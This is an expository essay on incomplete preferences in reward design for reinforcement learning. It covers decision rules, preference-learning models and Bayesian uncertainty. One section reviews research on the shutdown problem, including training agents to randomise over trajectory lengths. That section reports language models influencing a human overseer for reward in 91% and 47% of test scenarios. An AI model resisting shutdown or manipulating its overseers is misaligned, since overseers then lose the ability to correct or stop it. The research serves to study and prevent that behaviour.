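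Vamplew and colleagues also make the practical argument that an agent that receives separate scores for speed and safety can adapt quickly when the weights change, while one that has only ever received the total has to learn again. All these arguments, however, assume someone who knows what trade-off she wants, at least at any given time. Even lexicographic preferences are complete. The exchange hardly considers an advisor who has no settled trade-off.

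She does appear, at least by exclusion, in Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a preference relation over histories, and over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, and ask when some Markov reward ranks policies in exactly the same way. They prove that this is possible if and only if the relation satisfies five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, completeness among them. The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns what happens when the same step t is placed in front of two histories A and B. In terms of utilities, it requires

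u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. An earlier step may weaken a preference about what follows, but may not reverse it. The island task breaks this axiom, because a first pass on the left makes a second pass on the right better, and a first pass on the right makes it worse.

Without the fifth axiom, the other four still guarantee a scalar reward that depends on history. The designer pays the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that this may require a complete memory of the past, which a real agent or observer may not have. Their results allow the goals discussed so far to be sorted by what goes wrong:

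| Goal | Axiom it breaks | Can a scalar based on the whole history express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the islands on different sides | temporal γ-indifference | yes |
| Accept no extra risk of a fall to save time | continuity | no |
| Maximise speed while keeping expected damage under a limit | independence and continuity | no |
| Prefer neither route, without finding them equally good | completeness | no |

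The theorem therefore supports the reward hypothesis only for people whose goals satisfy the axioms. It is also another proof that no reward can express the advisor's incomplete preferences.

David Abel worked on both the 2021 paper and the theorem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, his later paper with Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), states this consequence outright: a reward function can encode only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. The paper recommends that designers know which axioms they accept when they write a reward function and remain open to other languages for describing goals, but it does not propose abandoning reward.

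### Does an agent that must act need a complete ranking?

A defender of scalar reward can accept the proof and deny that it matters. A vehicle at a fork must take one of the routes, whether or not the advisor has a ranking. An engineer can always describe the vehicle's behaviour as the pursuit of reward, for instance by assigning a reward of 1 to each move that matches that behaviour and 0 to any other. If the agent will act as though it had a ranking anyway, the defender can argue, the advisor might as well supply one at the start.

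An agent can choose an option without a complete ranking. With F, F+ and S available, it can discard F, because F+ is better, and take either of the others. It may take the other one next time, and it has no reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other. If the engineer's weight instead completes the ranking by giving F+ a score of 5.5 and S a score of 5, the agent takes F+ on every crossing and will sacrifice anything worth less than 0.5 to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly conclude that engineers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but do not amount to a single utility function.

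The defence also overlooks that the agent has to act but the advisor does not. Before the agent decides, it may gather experience or get a firm opinion from a second advisor. Either can settle a question the first advisor left open. But if the program forced her to enter a number, the ranking she invented counts against the new evidence as heavily as her real rankings do.

A policy needs a probability for every action, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 look the same whether the advisor was indifferent between two actions or could not compare them. The agent may have to lose this distinction when it acts, but that is no reason to discard it earlier, when the advisor gives her advice.

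### Reward as a description and as a training signal

So far, reward has served as a description of what somebody wants. Abel and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from a second role, in which reward is a signal that helps an agent learn. A training signal does not have to describe anyone's preferences accurately, provided that it produces the right behaviour. Scalar rewards might therefore be able to train an agent whose own preferences are incomplete.

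In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to create agents with incomplete preferences so that advanced agents would not resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews the argument that, under a set of plausible conditions, an agent that expects to do more good by running longer will favour preventing shutdown. Such theorems assume complete preferences, so Thornley and colleagues want an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

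Their test environment is a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. An attempt ends after four moves, unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best it can do is to collect the coin worth 2 in the short version and the coin worth 3 in the long one. An ordinary reward trains it to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues instead group the attempts into series and pay, for a coin of value c in attempt i,

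λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier attempts in the series that had the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most that the agent could have collected at that length, and λ is 0.9. The division by m makes a perfect short attempt and a perfect long one worth the same before the discount. If the agent has chosen the long version ten times in a row, a perfect long attempt next pays 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a perfect short one pays 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69.

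The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. In a series of two perfect attempts, the first receives a reward of 1. The second receives about 0.949 if it has the same length as the first and 1.054 if it has the other length. An agent that always chooses the same length therefore receives 1.949 in total, while one that chooses by a fair coin toss each time receives 2.001 on average. An agent with memory would alternate and receive 2.054. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one attempt, every optimal policy chooses all available lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

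Every payment in this scheme is a single real number, and the expected return still ranks all policies, with the coin-tosser at the top. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because the return describes complete preferences between policies, while the trained agent's incomplete preferences concern trajectories. With an ordinary Markov reward, coin-tossing could at best have tied for first, because every standard problem of that kind has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan note. The scheme works because the payment depends on past choices that the agent cannot observe.

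Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, using a tabular policy-gradient learner, as on the frozen lake. They scored how evenly each agent chose between the two lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 if it chose each with equal probability. The agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99, and the ordinary agents averaged 0.20. The agents trained with the new reward collected slightly less of the coin value available at their chosen length, 90% compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

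Randomising is weak evidence of incomplete preferences, though, because a person who is almost indifferent between two options may also choose differently on different occasions. This is the more usual interpretation, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adopts it for human choices. The small-improvement test can help distinguish the two. Thornley and colleagues removed the division by m and varied one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. From 0.1 to 10, the mixing score stayed above 0.5, so agents still chose the less frequent length at least 11% of the time. But they trained new agents for each value, so no single agent faced both the original choice and the improved one.

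Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing that in a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the coin task and tested it on 1,000 new ones with larger coins. The long option always offered the more valuable coin, by 1 to 25 units. A model trained with the ordinary reward took the long option all 1,000 times. The other model took it 436 times and the short one 564 times, and always collected the best coin for the length it had chosen. Its mixing score averaged 0.97 per prompt, so it could have settled on a single length in no more than about 3% of prompts. A model that was indifferent only at one exchange rate between time and coins would not mix so evenly across all those differences in coin value.

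The method also worked for neural networks that navigate unfamiliar grids, though less completely. On 200 test grids, Cullen and colleagues report mixing scores of about 0.75 and 0.77 for two learning algorithms, compared with 0 for agents trained with ordinary rewards. The agents trained to mix also collected 74% of the available coins, compared with 67% and 64% for those trained with ordinary rewards. The researchers suspect that randomising kept the mixing agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

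The evidence on shutdown itself is weaker. When Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 scenarios in which they could gain reward by influencing a human overseer, the ordinary model did so in 91% of them and the model trained to mix did so in 47%. That is an improvement, but roughly what a coin toss would produce. Thornley and colleagues anticipated the worry that an agent trained to randomise over lengths would also randomise over resisting shutdown. They argue that advanced agents in an uncertain world would not give anything up to shift the odds between lengths, because that would be like choosing to toss a coin and then paying to bias it. The 47% result does not yet support this argument.

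This method requires the designer to know before training starts which options are unranked. Thornley and colleagues decided in advance to leave trajectories of different lengths unranked, and built that decision into the count N and the division by m. A program could train a vehicle in the same way to alternate unpredictably between the fast route and the safe one, but only if someone had first specified that the advisor does not rank them, which she cannot do by giving each route a number.

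## Sets of rewards, and choosing when preferences stay incomplete

A program can leave two routes unranked if it stores more than one number for each. The simplest way is a *vector reward*, which gives the agent a separate score for each value, such as speed or safety, after every step. One route *Pareto-dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. If neither dominates the other, the program does not rank them.

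Pareto dominance ranks very few pairs. A route that scores (1,000, 0) does not dominate one that scores (0, 1), although almost any advisor would prefer the first. A *set of admissible reward functions* can rank more pairs. It contains every reward function the advisor accepts, and the program ranks two options only when all the functions agree, as in Aumann's theory. If she accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on the first value, the set has one function for each weight, and every function ranks (1,000, 0) higher. If she accepted every weight from 0 to 1, the result would be Pareto dominance again.

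An advisor can also give a *partial order* over goals instead of numbers, ranking some pairs of outcomes and leaving others unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a related representation, the CP-net, which is a graph of preferences about one feature at a time. They also mention vector-valued and interval-valued utilities.

### Why a probability distribution is different

Many programs that learn rewards store a probability distribution over them instead of a set. In Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, for example, the program holds a distribution over the weights and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each answer. This looks like a set with extra information, but the extra information removes the incompleteness as soon as the program averages over it. For two values,

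E[w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂] = w̄ x₁ + (1 − w̄) x₂

where w̄ is the average weight. The spread of the distribution has disappeared from the right-hand side. If all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are equally likely, the program ranks every pair of options exactly as it would with a single weight of 0.5.

Averaging suits only an advisor who has a true weight but does not know it. A set does not assume a true weight, but it must include or exclude each weight outright. If the set's lower bound is 0.3, for example, 0.3 counts as much as 0.5, and 0.29 does not count at all.

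### Five rules for choosing

The agent still has to act when its preferences are incomplete. Suppose it can choose A = (10, 0) or B = (0, 10), as before, or C = (4, 4), a compromise that never has the highest weighted sum. As the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, A's score rises from 3 to 7 and B's falls from 7 to 3, while C always scores 4.

*Maximality* permits an option if the advisor prefers no other option to it. C beats A at a weight of 0.3 and beats B at 0.7, so she prefers neither of them to C, and maximality permits all three. *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it is best under at least one admissible weight. C is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it.

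*Maximin* picks the option whose worst score is highest. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision under a given utility function as the best available utility minus the decision's utility. A's largest regret is 4, at 0.3, where A scores 3 and B scores 7. C's regret never exceeds 3, because no option scores above 7. *Averaging* picks the option with the highest mean score, here with all weights equally likely.

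| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximality** | undominated | undominated | undominated | A, B or C |
| **E-admissibility** | best if w ≥ 0.5 | best if w ≤ 0.5 | never best | A or B |
| **Maximin** (worst score) | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| **Minimax regret** (largest regret) | 4 | 4 | 3 | C |
| **Averaging** (mean score) | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |

Choosing C can be defended because the advisor has not settled on a weight and prefers neither A nor B to it, even though C would be a mistake at any weight she eventually settled on. Randomising removes this disagreement. An agent that tosses a fair coin between A and B gets (5, 5) on average, which beats C at every weight, so even maximality now excludes C. The coin toss also has a worst score of 5 and a largest regret of 2, both better than for any of the three options alone. But each crossing still ends with (10, 0) or (0, 10), so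 an advisor who wants a tolerable score on both values every time may reject the toss.

Maximin, minimax regret and averaging each give every option one number, so they all produce a complete ranking. Under maximin, for example, A+ = (11, 0) scores 3.3 and B scores 3, so the agent ranks A+ above B even though the advisor does not. Minimax regret also depends on which other options are available. If B is removed, A's largest regret falls to 1, because C is now the only other option and scores 4 to A's 3 at the weight of 0.3. C's largest regret is still 3, so the rule now chooses A instead of C.

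These rules also depend on the scale of the scores, which the advisor's preferences do not determine. Suppose she accepts only the two end weights, and an engineer doubles all the scores at weight 0.7. No comparison at that weight changes, so her preferences stay the same. Yet maximin now picks B, whose worst score is 6, and minimax regret picks A, whose largest regret is still 4. The doubling does not affect maximality or E-admissibility.

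It therefore seems best to keep the set of rewards as the record of what the advisor thinks, and to use a cautious rule only when the agent has to choose. Maximality and E-admissibility add no rankings, but they often leave several options, and the agent must pick one arbitrarily. Over a series of choices, it also needs a policy like Thornley's to avoid the money pump.

### Planning with a set of rewards

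*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) is an early application of reward sets to sequential decisions. People find it hard to put exact numbers on rewards, so Regan and Boutilier's program stores only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It then computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all rewards within those bounds. If that regret is 2, no other policy can do better by more than 2, whichever rewards within the bounds are correct.

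The computation alternates between finding the policy that does best against a short list of possible rewards and searching the whole set for the reward under which that policy loses most. The program adds this reward to the list and repeats both steps until the search finds nothing worse. The search is the slowest part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, and exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Letting those variables take fractional values makes the search much faster, and in tests on random problems the resulting error in the minimax regret was well under 10% on average.

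The program can also reduce regret by asking questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?" It asks mostly about actions whose reward bounds are far apart and that either the current policy or its strongest rival would take often. Regan and Boutilier tested this with simulated users on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 questions were enough to find a provably optimal policy, even though the bounds still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always halving the widest gap instead reduced the width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger test, the program allocated computing resources to two servers. It asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, and regret was close to zero after 200 questions.

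These results suggest that an agent can often act well while most of the advisor's imprecision remains. But they assume that a true reward generates the answers. Regan and Boutilier suggest handling the answer "I'm not sure" by assuming that the reward is close to b. This suits a user who is nearly indifferent at that point, but not the advisor who has never seen the far corner of the lake. If she is unsure whether a tile is worth at least 1, the program treats her ignorance as a fairly precise estimate that the tile is worth about 1.

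### Planning with partly ordered goals

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, start from a partial order instead of numbers. In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden on a battery that lasts 12 time steps. Rain prevents pollination, and the robot has to hide whenever a bird enters its cell. The owner, Bob, distinguishes four outcomes:

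- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower;
- p₂: two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids;
- p₃: tulips only;
- p₄: daisies only, orchids only, or nothing.

He likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and does not rank p₂ against p₃.

The program turns these goals into a *preference automaton*, a small state machine that tracks which flowers the robot has pollinated and in what order. Each state belongs to one of the four outcomes, and a graph over the outcomes stores Bob's ranking, including the missing comparison. The program then combines the automaton with a model of the garden, which increases the number of states from 10,460 to 36,649. Building both models takes about five seconds.

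A policy produces each outcome with some probability, so the planner has to extend Bob's order from outcomes to probability distributions. Rahmani and colleagues compare three ways to do this. The *weak* order uses the probabilities of achieving p₁, of achieving p₁ or p₂, and of achieving p₁ or p₃. One policy dominates another if all three probabilities are at least as high and at least one is higher. A policy certain to achieve p₂ scores (0, 1, 0) and one certain to achieve p₃ scores (0, 0, 1), so they remain unranked, as they are in Bob's order. The *weak\** order replaces the probability of p₁ with the probability of avoiding p₄, and the *strong* order uses all four probabilities.

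The orders can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose policy P yields p₂ or p₃ with equal probability, while Q yields p₁ or p₄ with equal probability. Both have a probability of 0.5 for "p₁ or p₂" and for "p₁ or p₃". Q dominates under the weak order because it is more likely to achieve p₁, while P dominates under weak\* because it is certain to avoid p₄. The strong order leaves the two unranked, which seems the most faithful to Bob, since he has not said how much risk of the worst outcome he would accept for a chance of the best. Rahmani and colleagues note that the strong order is known to give conservative results.

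To find undominated policies, the program gives each of the listed probabilities a weight and maximises the weighted sum. Computing every undominated policy is generally infeasible, so Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order. As their theorem predicts, no policy in a sample dominated another. But the policies differed greatly in what they did, as two results for the weak order show:

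| Weights on "p₁", "p₁ or p₂", "p₁ or p₃" | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.466, 0.412, 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.689 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |

The robot mostly achieves p₂ with the first set of weights and p₃ with the second, although Bob has given no reason to choose either set. Equal weights also favor one outcome over the other. With equal weights under the weak order, the robot achieves p₃ with probability 0.699 and p₂ with probability 0.053 when its movements are reliable. When it reaches the intended cell only 70% of the time, the probabilities are 0.120 for p₃ and 0.821 for p₂. The planner keeps Bob's preferences incomplete until the last step, when the weights and how reliably the robot moves determine which outcome is more likely.

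An earlier method, from Kulkarni and Fu's *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022), avoids weights. It searches for strategies that improve on the outcome currently within reach, either with certainty or with positive probability. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses a preference automaton in settings with more than one decision-maker.

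### Learning from forced comparisons

These planners need someone to state the set or the order. A common alternative is to show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. The program usually interprets the answers with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each option i has a score R(i) and

P(i chosen over j) = exp(βR(i)) / [exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))]

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher score. If β = 1, she picks it 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and she picks each option 50% of the time when the scores are equal. The program looks for the scores that make her actual answers most probable.

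Barnett and colleagues explain that in this model, a teacher's occasional mistakes show that two options are close in value, whereas a teacher who always chooses the better option does not show how much better it is. But if a teacher cannot rank two options and picks one at random, the choices look the same as those of a teacher who finds the options almost equal.

Suppose an advisor in the small-improvement test picks at random between A and B and between A+ and B, but chooses A+ over A 95% of the time. If the data include each comparison equally often and β is 1, the best fit places B's reward halfway between those of A and A+. The fitted model then predicts that she will choose A+ over B 66% of the time and B over A 66% of the time, although she has no preference in either pair. It also understates the preference she does have, predicting that she will choose A+ over A only 79% of the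 time.

### Ties, skips and "cannot compare"

A model that Roger Davidson published in 1970 adds "equal" as an answer. If δ is the difference between the two scores, then

P(equal) = ν / (exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2) + ν)

where ν reflects how readily the person reports ties. This probability is highest when δ = 0, so every "equal" draws the two scores together. That is correct for someone who is indifferent. If an advisor ticks "equal" because the form has no better answer, she gives the program the same false report as before.

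If the advisor skips a question, the program usually discards the pair. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) describe this as common practice and object that it treats a reasonable answer as a failure of rationality. The program also still ends up ranking the discarded pair. Suppose the advisor prefers (24, 0) to (0, 10) and (0, 10) to (4, 0), but skips every comparison in between. Any weight from about 0.29 to 0.71 fits both answers. A program that learns a single weight will pick one in that range and use it to rank all the pairs she skipped. The data would be the same if she had a definite weight of 0.5 and had been asked only those two questions.

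Drago and colleagues therefore make "cannot compare" a separate answer with its own effect on the learned rewards. Their model gives each option several scores, one for each value, and makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of a number. For two values, with δ₁ and δ₂ as the differences in score, the numbers are:

| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| **first is better** | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
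| **second is better** | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| **equal** | α |
| **cannot compare** | γ\|δ₁ − δ₂\|/√2 + β |

Here β measures the person's general readiness to say "cannot compare", and γ measures how strongly conflict between the values raises the probability of that answer. With a single value and no "cannot compare" option, the model reduces to Davidson's. If the "equal" option is also removed, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

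The model is closely related to sets of weights. If β = 0 and γ is about 0.283, "first is better" is more probable than "cannot compare" exactly when the first option scores higher at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. With α = 1, the probability of "cannot compare" is 92% for A against B and 93% for A+ against B, so a small improvement to A does not produce a ranking between it and B.

Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more values, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss function. An algorithm that improves its fit step by step may therefore stop short of the best solution, and their bound on the resulting error grows with the share of "cannot compare" answers. Even unlimited data does not identify the rewards completely. With two values, the program can recover both, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets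 of rewards fit equally well, although every set has the same sum.

*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns a preference automaton from pairs labelled as strict preference, indifference or incomparability. The algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton if the sample of comparisons is rich enough. In general, however, deciding whether some automaton of a given size fits the comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

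Both papers take the label "incomparable" at face value. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also choose it because the question is ambiguous or the data are incomplete, but they model only conflicts between values. If the advisor in the corner of the lake says she cannot compare two tiles she has never seen, their program will infer a sharp conflict, perhaps between speed and safety. A form could offer separate answers for a tie, a conflict and a lack of knowledge. People can make at least one of these distinctions, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely confused a tie with not knowing how they ranked two gambles.

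### Asking the person, or leaving the choice to her

The program can also respond to an unranked pair by asking the person a question. In the example with A, B and C, it could ask whether the weight on the first value is at least 0.5. Either answer would leave a range of weights in which one option, either A or B, is always best, so the largest regret would fall from 3, the figure for C, to zero. The question is worth asking if the burden of asking is less than 3 on the same scale.

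The calculation assumes that the advisor can answer. An advisor who has a weight but has never thought about it may find it by considering the question, but one with no settled trade-off can only refuse again or make up an answer. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment suggests that more facts may not help her either.

Repeated questions can even do harm. Barnett and colleagues' program keeps asking questions until its distribution over the weights is narrow enough, and they prove that the distribution converges to the true weights if the teachers follow the Bradley–Terry model. An advisor who picks at random whenever she cannot rank two options does not follow that model. Her answers would still narrow the distribution, but around a weight she does not hold.

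The agent can instead leave the decision to the advisor. She may be able to pick a route without ranking the two, just as the agent can, and some advisors will want to make that choice themselves. But the vehicle has to wait for her answer, and waiting is an option with its own scores. A robot with 12 time steps of battery cannot wait long. She also needs a short list to choose from, and a planner may produce a thousand undominated policies. If she picks the safe route, the program should record only that she picked it, because treating the choice as a preference would add a ranking she declined to give.

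## Ignorance, and how uncertainty differs from belief

An engineer asks two advisors how likely a passage on the lake is to hold a vehicle, and both answer 0.5. One has watched 98 vehicles try the passage, and 49 got across. The other, a newcomer, has watched none and says 0.5 only because she has no reason to favour either outcome.

The two advisors have the same *belief*, which is the conclusion the evidence favours and by how much. They differ in *uncertainty*, which is how little evidence there is. The economist Keynes calls the amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of an argument in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. New evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but it always adds weight. He loosely compares probability to the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, and weight to their sum. For the passage, the difference is zero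 for both advisors, while the sum is 98 for one and zero for the other.

### What three more crossings change

A *Beta distribution* can describe each advisor's belief about the passage's unknown success rate. Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to the first number, and each failure adds 1 to the second. The mean of Beta(m, n) is m/(m + n). The newcomer therefore has Beta(1, 1), and the experienced advisor has Beta(50, 50). Both advisors now watch three vehicles cross safely.

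| | Newcomer | Experienced advisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean before** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Standard deviation before** | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| **Distribution after three successes** | Beta(4, 1) | Beta(53, 50) |
| **Mean after** | 0.80 | 0.515 |

The difference can also affect what the agent should do before any new evidence arrives. Suppose a vehicle has ten crossings to make, a failed attempt only sends it back to shore, and another route is known to work 55% of the time. Using that route every time gives 5.5 expected successes. Under the newcomer's distribution, trying the passage once, then staying with it if the attempt succeeds and switching if it fails, gives about 5.98. Under the experienced advisor's distribution, the passage is not worth trying, because even nine successes in a row would raise its estimated success rate to only 54%, still below the other route's 55%.

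Keynes doubted that weight mattered much in practice. He saw that a person who knows little should often start by learning more, but he found no principle for deciding when to stop. In a problem as small as this one, the distribution is enough to decide that.

Adding weight to a belief usually narrows its spread, but it can also widen it. An advisor who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees eight successes has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.09. If the next attempt fails, the standard deviation rises to 0.11, even though she has more evidence. A program that measures uncertainty by the spread would treat her as less informed after the ninth observation.

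### Bets on a half-known urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that the amount and quality of evidence affect people's choices as well as their estimates. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and one ball is drawn. Most of the people he asked preferred a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black, and most also preferred a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow".

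No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. In the second pair, both bets win on yellow, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red. In both pairs, people chose the bet whose chance of winning they knew.

Ellsberg was interested in people who kept to these choices after they had thought about them. One of them was Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that a rational person acts on a single set of probabilities. To describe such choices, Ellsberg proposed a rule that mixes the expected payoff under a best estimate with the lowest expected payoff that the evidence allows:

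value = ρ × estimate + (1 − ρ) × worst case

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. With equal numbers of black and yellow balls as the estimate and ρ = 0.5, the rule reproduces both choices:

| Bet | Estimate | Worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| **Black** | $33.33 | $0 | $16.67 |
| **Red or yellow** | $66.67 | $33.33 | $50.00 |
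| **Black or yellow** | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Koundouri, Pittis and Samartzis, in *Counterfactual Priors*, argue that this aversion to unknown chances leaves people with incoherent beliefs. They trace it to the contrast between known and unknown probabilities. Their criticism is somewhat persuasive when there is only one draw. A person who bets once has no later choice to improve, so it is less clear why she should care about the weight of her evidence. The vehicle with ten crossings can use what it learns on the first, so it has a reason to record an advisor's uncertainty whichever side of this dispute is right.

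### Why 0.5 cannot stand for ignorance

Dagenais and David object that traditional probability forces an advisor with no knowledge to choose 0.5. Even 0.5 may not be the right number. It comes from the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when no evidence favours one of them, and the result depends on how someone lists the alternatives.

Suppose an advisor knows nothing about a tile, and exactly one of the four moves from it is best. If an engineer asks her whether "right" is the best move, there are two possible answers, so the principle of indifference gives "right" a probability of 1/2. If he asks which of the four moves is best, it gives "right" a probability of 1/4. Asking only yes-or-no questions doesn't remove the conflict, because each of the four moves would get 1/2, and the probabilities would add up to 2 instead of 1.

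Dagenais and David use a starting probability of 0.25 for the statement that an action is beneficial, which makes sense if one action in four is. But on the start tile of the 4×4 lake, moving right and moving down both begin a six-move route to the goal, so by that standard half the actions are beneficial. Choosing either 0.25 or 0.5 requires knowing something about the task.

A continuous quantity does not even have a natural list of alternatives to count. Suppose the advisor knows only that a vehicle takes between one and three minutes to drive 600 metres. If she spreads her probability evenly over the time, the trip has a 50% chance of taking less than 2 minutes. But the same facts mean that the speed is between 200 and 600 metres a minute. If she spreads her probability evenly over the speed, it has a 50% chance of exceeding 400 metres a minute, which means a trip of less than 1.5 minutes.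 Both answers can be right only if the trip has no chance of taking between 1.5 and 2 minutes, and she has no evidence for that.

George Boole had already rejected 1/2 as the expression of complete ignorance in the nineteenth century. He preferred the indefinite form 0/0.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can agree that 0.5 is a poor way to report ignorance without giving up probability. A distribution over success rates, also called a *second-order probability*, represents both belief and uncertainty. In Beta(m, n), the mean gives the belief, and the sum m + n grows with the evidence. Dagenais and David note that statisticians and economists often describe uncertainty in this way. Their objection therefore applies to reporting only a single probability, not to probability theory as a whole.

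Even on this reply, one number is not enough. The program needs each advisor's whole distribution and must keep it after making a decision. The mean is enough to decide about a single crossing, but the distribution determines how much the result should change the decision about the next.

The Bayesian also has to choose a starting distribution, and ignorance does not determine that choice. Keynes discusses this difficulty for an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls, and it also arises with ten unseen tiles. If the advisor considers every possible number of sound tiles, from none to ten, equally likely, finding one sound tile raises the probability that the next is sound from 1/2 to 2/3. If she considers every possible map of the ten tiles equally likely, the probability stays at 1/2 however many sound tiles she finds. Keynes favoured the second method. It seems the worse choice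 on a lake, because neighbouring tiles share the same weather, but the advisor has to know something about ice to judge that.

### Five states behind one answer

An advisor can decline to judge a statement for reasons that have nothing to do with how much evidence she has. Take the sentence "The vehicle should go through [2, 1] rather than [1, 2]." She might neither agree nor disagree in any of these situations:

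| State | Her situation | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignorance of facts** | She has never seen either tile. | A look at the tiles |
| **Conflicting evidence** | One scout reports a hole at [2, 1], and an equally reliable scout reports one at [1, 2]. | A check of either report |
| **Known even odds** | A crew will break the ice on one of the tiles just before the vehicle arrives, and a fair coin will decide which. | Nothing before the toss |
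| **Indifference** | Both tiles are sound, both routes take six moves, and she cares about nothing else. | Nothing needs settling |
| **Incomparability** | Rough ice on [2, 1] costs time and thin ice on [1, 2] may damage the vehicle. She knows the facts but cannot rank the two. | A settled trade-off between time and damage |

On a form that accepts only a number from 0 to 1, she might enter 0.5 in all five cases. It makes the most sense for the coin toss, where it is an actual chance. For indifference and incomparability, 0.5 isn't the probability of anything she is unsure about.

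The small-improvement test separates indifference from incomparability. Like an indifferent advisor, one who faces the coin toss prefers the route through [2, 1] once it becomes slightly quicker. But an ignorant advisor who accepts a whole range of probabilities may still have no preference, so the test cannot separate ignorance from incomparability. Showing her the tiles can separate them, because it removes ignorance but not incomparability.

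Conflicting evidence is easy to mistake for knowledge that the odds are even. In the passage example, if one scout reports a success rate of 95% and an equally trusted scout reports 5%, the average is again 0.5. A single safe crossing then makes the optimistic scout far more credible and raises the estimate to about 0.905. The same crossing would raise the newcomer's estimate to 0.67, and it would not change the estimate of someone who knows that the true rate is 0.5. A program that stores only the balance and amount of evidence may treat two detailed but contradictory reports as solid knowledge of an even chance. To avoid this, it needs to store a distribution with two peaks or a record of who reported what.

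### When false beliefs look like goals

An advisor can also be wrong without feeling uncertain, and a program that learns from her choices may then mistake her error for a goal. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* examines this problem for people who compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. In its main example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the robot is on tile 2 in a row of eight, the treasure is on tile 8, and each move gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one move to the left, and clip B shows two to the right.

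| | Cost within the clip | Total cost if the row ends in walls | Total cost if the row wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clip A** | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| **Clip B** | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Someone who knows about the walls prefers B. Someone who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right prefers A, because she expects it to reach the treasure one move later. Both want the same thing. A program built on the assumption that people judge only the rewards inside a clip cannot explain a preference for B, since the rewards in B add up to less.

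W. Bradley Knox and colleagues had proposed a model in which people judge each move by its *advantage*, the move's value minus that of the best available move. The model takes the future into account, but it requires the person's picture of the environment to be correct. If she prefers A and the program assumes she knows about the walls, it will infer that she sees a large reward at the left end of the row.

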